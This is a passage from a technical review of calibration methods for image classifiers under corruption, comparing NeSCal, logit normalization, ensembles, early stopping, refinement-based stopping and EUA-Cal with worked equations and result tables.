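Once an ordinary network gets every training prediction right, this share is highest when the network is certain about all of them, so the loss no longer trains it to be uncertain about any. When Horowitz and Gal added a related penalty, s-AvUC, to cross-entropy, the ECE on corrupted images changed by at most two points for all five networks. Krishnan and Tickoo used a different kind of network, so this doesn't contradict their results.

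### Making similar images agree

After some initial training, Horowitz and Gal's own method, NeSCal, finds each training image's ten nearest neighbours according to the network's internal features. It then continues cross-entropy training with an extra penalty when neighbours receive different probabilities. The penalty fades towards the end of training.

They also work out when agreement should help. Let a be the true chance that a prediction is right, and let e be its confidence minus a. Suppose that two neighbours have the same predicted class, and each takes the average of their two confidences. This lowers their total expected squared error only if

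$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\left[(e_i - e_j)^2\right]$$

where the average is over repeated training runs. If both predictions have a 75% chance of being right and their confidences are 0.95 and 0.55, averaging corrects both. If both confidences are 0.95, averaging changes nothing.

Averaging therefore can't remove an error that neighbours share. Overconfidence under blur or noise is largely such an error, so NeSCal should help less than focal loss, and it did. Its ECE on corrupted images was lower than that of cross-entropy for four of the five networks, but higher than that of focal loss for all five. For the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C, NeSCal's ECE was 18.58%, against 12.83% for focal loss.

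NeSCal improved accuracy on corrupted images by 0.7 to 1.8 points over cross-entropy. On clean images, it had a lower NLL than focal loss after temperature scaling for all five networks. A loss may still be useful if it improves the predictions in other ways, even if temperature scaling sets the overall scale of the logits.

### Fixing the size of the logits

Logit normalization acts directly on the growth of the logits. Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization*. During training, it divides the logits z by their own length and by a constant τ before the softmax:

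$$-\ln\frac{e^{z_y/(\tau\|z\|)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/(\tau\|z\|)}}$$

where y is the correct class. Doubling all the logits also doubles their length, so the loss stays the same. The network can no longer lower the loss by enlarging its logits after it has classified an image correctly, which is exactly what the weight-growth account blames for overconfidence.

High confidence is still possible, because training can change the direction of the logits. With C classes, the correct class can lead all the others by at most

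$$\frac{1}{\tau}\sqrt{\frac{C}{C-1}}$$

With ten classes and τ = 0.2, this lead is 5.3 logits and the highest possible confidence is 0.956. With τ = 0.04, it is practically 1. So how much the method limits confidence depends on τ, much as the effect of focal loss depends on γ.

Normalization could be harmful on corrupted images if the network also applied it at test time. Suppose blur shrinks the logits from 6, 0 and 0 to 3, 0 and 0. With an ordinary softmax, the confidence falls from 0.995 to 0.909. Normalized logits would be the same in both cases, so the confidence wouldn't fall. Kang and colleagues found that features often shrink on unfamiliar images, and normalization would discard some of that information. Skipping normalization at test time avoids this, but the training loss doesn't determine the length of the raw logits, so they may need their own temperature.

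Wei and colleagues focused on separating familiar images from out-of-distribution ones, and a network that does this well may still be poorly calibrated on corrupted images. One could test the weight-growth explanation on corrupted images by training the same network with and without normalization, fitting a temperature to each on clean images, and comparing their expected calibration error at every severity.

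### How do losses compare with ensembles?

Ensembles appear to help more than any of these losses. In the 2019 benchmark by Ovadia and colleagues, ensembles of ten networks lowered the median ECE on corrupted images by about 70% on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Temperature scaling lowered it by about 60% on CIFAR-10 and 30% on ImageNet. Horowitz and Gal's reduction of 37 to 44% with focal loss is an average for other networks, so the comparison is approximate. Focal loss seems roughly comparable to temperature scaling and clearly weaker than an ensemble, but unlike an ensemble, it adds almost no computation to training.

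Roschewitz and colleagues combined random sets of three from the networks they had already trained. Even these small ensembles were clearly better calibrated on shifted images than their individual members, whichever recalibration method the researchers used. Without recalibration, ensembles trained with label smoothing and entropy regularization still had lower ECE on shifted images than ensembles trained with cross-entropy in all eight tasks, but they had higher ECE on unshifted images in five.

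Applying temperature scaling to each network before averaging gave lower ECE on shifted images, while applying it to the finished ensemble often gave lower ECE on unshifted ones. This makes sense because averaging calibrated networks tends to produce an underconfident ensemble. Fitting a temperature afterwards removes that underconfidence, which would otherwise have offset some of the overconfidence on shifted images.

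Adding textures to the recalibration images helped single networks but often made ensembles worse. Averaging the members' predictions already lowers confidence, so raising each member's temperature can lower it too far. Roschewitz and colleagues got their best overall results by fine-tuning several foundation models, applying ordinary temperature scaling to each, and averaging their predictions.

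## Does early stopping help?

Early stopping can improve calibration on clean images, but a network stopped early enough to be well calibrated makes more mistakes than a fully trained one. Temperature scaling after full training avoids these extra mistakes. There is almost no direct evidence for corrupted images, but the known causes of overconfidence suggest that early stopping would help only a little, if at all.

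Early stopping might help because overconfidence grows late in training. An engineer can choose which epoch to keep by measuring error, NLL or ECE on held-out images, but these scores reach their best values at very different epochs.

### Which epoch to keep

Mukhoti and colleagues compared these scores for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, once with cross-entropy and once with FLSD-53, their focal loss schedule. For each loss, they picked the epochs with the lowest validation ECE, NLL and error. The table gives results on clean test images, with error and ECE in percent.

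| Epoch picked by | Cross-entropy: epoch | Error | ECE | FLSD-53: epoch | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest ECE | 151 | 7.34 | 1.69 | 257 | 5.52 | 0.85 |
| Lowest NLL | 153 | 6.69 | 2.28 | 266 | 5.34 | 1.33 |
| Lowest error | 344 | 5.00 | 4.46 | 343 | 4.99 | 1.43 |
| No stopping | 350 | 4.95 | 4.35 | 350 | 4.98 | 1.55 |

With cross-entropy, stopping at the lowest ECE removed about 60% of the calibration error but raised the number of mistakes by almost half, from 495 to 734 on the 10,000 test images. Stopping at the lowest NLL had the same two effects, both slightly smaller. Stopping at the lowest classification error selected a network from the last few epochs, so it did not improve calibration.

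Temperature scaling gives a better result than any of these. After scaling, the fully trained cross-entropy network had an ECE of 1.35% and its error stayed at 4.95%, both lower than for the network from epoch 151. Scaling the epoch 151 network too might bring its ECE below 1.35%, but it would still make 734 mistakes.

Early stopping raised the error less with focal loss than with cross-entropy. The network from epoch 257 had an ECE of 0.85% and an error of 5.52%. With temperature scaling, the fully trained FLSD-53 network had an ECE of 0.95% and an error of 4.98%. The early-stopped network's ECE was only 0.1 points lower, which isn't worth 54 more mistakes per 10,000 images. These results come from one architecture on one dataset, so the size of the trade-off may differ elsewhere.

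The epoch numbers carry over even less. Mukhoti and colleagues cut the learning rate to a tenth after epoch 150 and again after epoch 250. Cross-entropy reached its best ECE one epoch after the first cut and its best NLL three epochs after it, while FLSD-53 reached its best ECE and NLL 7 and 16 epochs after the second cut. A cut in the learning rate usually lowers the error at once, but confidence grows more slowly, so just after a cut the network has much of the accuracy without much of the overconfidence. Logits grow more slowly with focal loss, which is probably why that network could also benefit from the second cut.

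Mukhoti and colleagues also chose their epochs after training had finished. A rule that stops training once the score stops improving could do worse, because it might stop at epoch 120, before the learning rate first drops.

For the raw predictions in the table, no stopping rule gives both the best calibration and the best accuracy. But someone who plans to rescale the network's outputs doesn't need to choose a stopping rule for its calibration.

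### Splitting the loss in two

Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, build a stopping rule on this idea. They divide the expected loss of a classifier f, which they call its risk, into two parts:

$$\text{Risk}(f) = \underbrace{\text{Risk}(f) - \min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\min_g \text{Risk}(g \circ f)}_{\text{refinement error}}$$

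Here g is any function that maps the network's predicted probabilities to new ones without using the image. The calibration error is how much the best such g reduces the loss, and the refinement error is the loss that remains.

Statisticians had long used another form of this decomposition, which defines calibration error as the average divergence between the predicted probabilities and the corresponding true frequencies. Berta and colleagues prove that the two forms agree for every proper loss. Their version is easier to use because one can estimate both parts by recalibrating a network and measuring how far the loss falls. This calibration error has the units of the loss, so its values aren't comparable with ECE.

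To see how the split affects early stopping, suppose a network is trained on two classes and, at each of three epochs, gives every image the same confidence.

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss | Calibration error | Refinement error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 90% | 0.325 | 0 | 0.325 |
| 100 | 92% | 95% | 0.287 | 0.008 | 0.279 |
| 200 | 94% | 99.5% | 0.323 | 0.096 | 0.227 |

Calibration error is lowest at epoch 50 and refinement error at epoch 200. The loss is lowest at epoch 100, where neither error is at its minimum. Stopping there and recalibrating the network reduces the loss only from 0.287 to 0.279. The network from epoch 200 has a higher loss before recalibration, but recalibrating it with a temperature of 1.92 reduces the loss to 0.227.

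Real networks can have a large calibration error by the end of training. The fully trained cross-entropy ResNet-50 of Mukhoti and colleagues had a test NLL of 0.412 on CIFAR-10. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, lowered it to 0.204, so at least half of the loss was calibration error. For the FLSD-53 network, scaling only lowered the NLL from 0.176 to 0.174. A rising NLL during cross-entropy training is therefore weak evidence that the network has stopped learning anything useful.

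### Why the two errors reach their minima at different times

Berta and colleagues say that overfitting in deep networks raises calibration error on new images late in training. Meanwhile, the network may still be getting better at telling the classes apart, which lowers refinement error.

They show this with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whose validation loss was lowest after the calibration error reached its minimum but before the refinement error did. They trained it without weight decay to exaggerate the effect, so the gap between the two minima should be smaller in ordinary training.

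The same separation occurs in a model simple enough to solve. Take two equally common classes whose features have normal distributions with different means and the same covariance. Two numbers then describe any linear classifier that does better than chance. Berta and colleagues call the first its expertise, a, which depends on how well the weights point in the best direction. It determines the error rate,

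$$\text{error} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{a}{2}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The second is the confidence level, s, which grows with the length of the weights. Refinement error depends only on a. Calibration error is zero when s equals a, and otherwise dividing the logits by a temperature of s/a removes it completely.

The earlier one-feature example for noisy cameras illustrates this. The ideal classifier, with the logit 2x, has expertise a = 2 and confidence level s = 2. The overfitted one, with the logit 4x, has the same expertise but a confidence level of 4, so it needs a temperature of 2. The training loss doesn't force expertise and confidence level to match on new data.

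Berta and colleagues then analyse logistic regression with a penalty on large weights, in the limit of many features and many examples. They vary the strength of the penalty instead of the training time, using weaker penalties to represent longer training. In their main example, there are half as many features as training examples and the best possible error is 10%. Calibration error and refinement error are lowest at different penalties, and choosing the penalty by refinement error lowers the final cross-entropy by 2%. Simulations with 2,000 examples matched the theory closely. For other kinds of data, the reduction reaches 25%.

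Whether calibration error or refinement error reaches its minimum first depends on the data. If most features are about equally informative, calibration error is almost always lowest at a stronger penalty than refinement error is, which corresponds to an earlier epoch. Berta and colleagues see the same order in computer vision. If a few good features are mixed with many poor ones, refinement error reaches its minimum first. A stopping rule should therefore choose the epoch where refinement error is lowest, whether that comes before or after the minimum of calibration error.

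### Refine first, calibrate afterwards

No one can search over every possible function g with a few thousand validation images, because some function would fit those images almost perfectly by chance. Berta and colleagues therefore allow only temperature scaling. Their procedure has three steps:

1. After every epoch, fit a temperature on the validation images and record the validation cross-entropy with that temperature.
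2. At the end of training, keep the epoch with the lowest recorded value.
3. Apply temperature scaling to the network from that epoch.

The first step takes little compute because the loss is convex in 1/T, so a simple search finds the minimum. The method uses the same images to fit the temperature and to score the epoch. On tabular data, Berta and colleagues found that separating the two with cross-validation brought no improvement, presumably because a single parameter can't overfit much.

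To test the procedure on images, they trained a ResNet-18 and a WideResNet ten times each on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN house numbers. Each run lasted 300 epochs, and they held out a tenth of the training images for validation. The table gives the NLL on clean test images after temperature scaling for different stopping scores, and the accuracy in percent for two of them.

| Dataset and network | NLL, stopped on NLL | NLL, stopped on accuracy | NLL, stopped on refinement | Accuracy, stopped on NLL | Accuracy, stopped on refinement |
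|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.155 | 0.154 | 94.6 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.123 | 0.122 | 0.120 | 95.9 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 1.001 | 0.983 | 73.2 | 73.0 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.771 | 78.4 | 78.5 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.124 | 0.119 | 96.9 | 97.0 |
| SVHN, WideResNet | 0.109 | 0.112 | 0.109 | 97.3 | 97.3 |

Stopping on refinement gave the lowest NLL in every row, with one tie. The gain over stopping on raw NLL was about 3% on CIFAR-100, where it clearly exceeded the variation between runs. On CIFAR-10 the confidence intervals overlapped, and on SVHN there was practically no gain. Stopping on validation accuracy, which needs no temperature, gave nearly as low an NLL on CIFAR-10.

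The effect on ECE was even smaller. After temperature scaling, ECE on CIFAR-10 was 0.6 or 0.7% for every stopping score. On CIFAR-100 it was 1.6% when refinement was the stopping score and between 1.8 and 2.1% for the others. With temperature scaling, the choice of epoch therefore mainly affects how informative the predictions are and hardly affects their calibration on clean images.

Berta and colleagues suggest stopping on the Brier score for people who don't want to fit a temperature after every epoch, because sharp changes in calibration error affect it less. In their results, it worked as well as refinement on CIFAR-10 but no better than raw NLL on CIFAR-100, with 1.014 for the ResNet-18 and 0.803 for the WideResNet.

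The comparison also covered 196 tabular datasets, using decision trees as well as neural networks. Stopping on refinement helped on most of the larger datasets. The advantage became visible at about 10,000 examples, including 1,600 for validation, and results on smaller datasets were noisy, so a hospital with a few hundred labelled scans should not expect much from it.

Ranjan, Garg and colleagues had proposed a similar way of choosing the epoch a year earlier, in *Post-Hoc Reversal* (2024). Berta and colleagues report that the earlier paper found large gains from comparing epochs by their loss after recalibration or similar steps, but did not link them to refinement error. Such gains are possible only if these steps change which epoch has the lowest loss, since otherwise comparing epochs before or after the steps would select the same network.

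### Using an early network as a teacher

A different approach is to train to the end but make the final network remember how uncertain it used to be. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, call their version EUA-Cal. They first train with cross-entropy up to an early epoch, which they select on validation images, and freeze a copy of the network. Training then runs for the full number of epochs with the loss

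$$-\ln p_y + \alpha\,\text{KL}(e\,\|\,p) + \beta\,\text{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

where p is the current prediction, y the correct class and e the frozen network's prediction for the same image. The third distribution, q, comes from the frozen network's features. For each class Xie and colleagues average the features of its training images, giving more weight to images that the early network classified confidently. They then turn the similarity between an image's features and each class average into probabilities. Both α and β lie between 0.1 and 0.3.

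For a single image, this loss is lowest when p is a weighted average of the label, e and q:

$$p = \frac{\text{label} + \alpha\,e + \beta\,q}{1 + \alpha + \beta}$$

With α = β = 0.2, the target for the correct class is 0.997 if that class has probability 0.99 in both e and q, and 0.886 if it has probability 0.6 in both. Because these targets are below 1, the logits have a finite optimum, as they do under label smoothing, but here harder images get lower targets.

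Xie and colleagues also tried a network from late in training as the frozen copy. The table gives the ECE of a ResNet-50 on clean images, in percent, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss, γ = 2 | EUA-Cal, late copy | EUA-Cal, early copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.36 (94.57) | 1.81 (94.40) | 2.14 (94.78) | 0.54 (94.63) |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.19 (76.75) | 1.77 (75.88) | 6.24 (78.11) | 1.28 (77.66) |
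| Tiny-ImageNet | 5.54 (64.45) | 1.57 (62.94) | 3.63 (66.15) | 1.38 (65.31) |

The early copy gave the lowest ECE on all three datasets and slightly higher accuracy than cross-entropy. But even the late copy achieved 37–46% of the early copy's reduction in ECE, so a good part of the benefit must come from training on softened targets of any kind, and the rest from using early ones.

These tables don't include the obvious competitor, a cross-entropy network with temperature scaling. In other studies it reached an ECE of about 1% on CIFAR-10. EUA-Cal may still be better, but these tables don't show that.

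The early copy came from epoch 60 on both CIFAR datasets and epoch 40 on Tiny-ImageNet, exactly when the learning rate was first cut. On the CIFAR datasets, a copy from epoch 40 made the final network less accurate, and later copies made it more overconfident. As in the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, the best epoch seems to depend heavily on the learning-rate schedule.

Xie and colleagues believe that longer training destroys information about which images are difficult. They sorted CIFAR-10 images by the network's confidence early in training and found that, under cross-entropy, the confidence of the uncertain group rose until it nearly matched that of the certain group. Wang and colleagues make a similar argument about easy and hard images, but Xie and colleagues blame cross-entropy itself. However, the refinement error that Berta and colleagues measured on held-out images kept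 falling after calibration had begun to deteriorate, so on balance the later network's predictions for new images contained more information than the earlier network's.

### What happens on corrupted images?

A brief search found no study that measures ECE on corrupted images at several epochs of the same training run, which would show whether early stopping helps under corruption. The closest results all involve other factors besides early stopping.

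Xie and colleagues tested EUA-Cal on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, and report that it had lower ECE than most of the other methods at every severity level on both datasets. But this result is for a fully trained network that had an early network as its teacher. They don't report how the early network itself does on corrupted images, which a test of early stopping would need.

*Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) combines frequency filtering with a correction to the gradients, starting at epoch 200 by default. It varies this starting epoch, not the epoch at which training stops, and measures ECE on corrupted CIFAR images. Starting at the outset could reduce accuracy on clean images, and starting very late left too few training steps to improve calibration under corruption. This suggests that the late part of training matters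 for calibration under corruption, but not that one should skip it. *Meta-Calibration* (2021) uses early stopping on clean validation images and tests on CIFAR-10-C, but it does not vary whether early stopping is used.

Horowitz and Gal also used early stopping in their comparison of losses, described in the previous section, and their cross-entropy networks were still much worse calibrated on corrupted images than on clean ones. But they used the same stopping rule for all the losses, so the comparison can't show how much the rule helped.

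### What to expect

If late training mostly enlarges the logits, stopping early acts like a fixed temperature above 1. Like focal loss and temperature scaling, it can't adjust for noise or blur in an image, and it also leaves the network less accurate.

The two-number model of Berta and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. An expertise of 2.9 corresponds to an error of 7.4%, and an expertise of 3.3 to an error of 4.9%. These are close to the errors of the stopped and fully trained networks, respectively, of Mukhoti and colleagues. Suppose the stopped network is calibrated on clean images and the fully trained network's logits are 2.5 times too large, in line with its fitted temperature. Suppose also that noise raises the variance of the scores within each class from 1 to 4, as in the one-feature example.

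| Network | Accuracy, clean | Confidence, clean | Accuracy, noisy | Confidence, noisy | Gap under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped early | 92.6% | 92.6% | 76.6% | 92.8% | 16.2 points |
| Fully trained | 95.1% | 98.2% | 79.5% | 97.6% | 18.1 points |
| Fully trained, rescaled | 95.1% | 95.1% | 79.5% | 94.1% | 14.6 points |

Early stopping narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy on noisy images by about two points, and rescaling the fully trained network narrows it by three and a half. The rescaled network is also more accurate than the early-stopped one on both clean and noisy images. Both networks, like the fully trained network without rescaling, remain badly overconfident under noise, because the noise causes most of the gap and none of them can correct for it.

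This calculation assumes that noise disturbs both networks equally, which may be wrong. In its last epochs, a network might learn to rely on fine detail that noise easily destroys. If noise raised the variance of the later network's scores to 6 instead of 4, its accuracy would fall to 75.0%. Even after rescaling, it would be overconfident by 19.6 points, more than the stopped network. The case for early stopping under corruption therefore depends on whether late training makes a network more fragile. Logit growth alone is not a reason to stop early, because a temperature can correct it more easily.

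One could also choose the stopping epoch using corrupted validation images instead of clean ones. Because the classifier is more overconfident on those images, the epoch with the lowest ECE would probably be even earlier, which would reduce accuracy further. Raising the softmax temperature lowers confidence just as well without reducing accuracy, so it seems the better method.

A first test would need only one training run. One would save the network every ten epochs, fit a temperature to each copy on clean images, and measure ECE and accuracy on CIFAR-10-C at every severity, with and without the temperature. If late training only enlarges the logits, ECE should rise towards the end of the run without the temperature, but stay level or fall with it. If ECE rises even with the temperature, late training harms calibration in a way that a temperature fitted on clean images can't correct, and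 stopping early would be worth some loss of clean accuracy.
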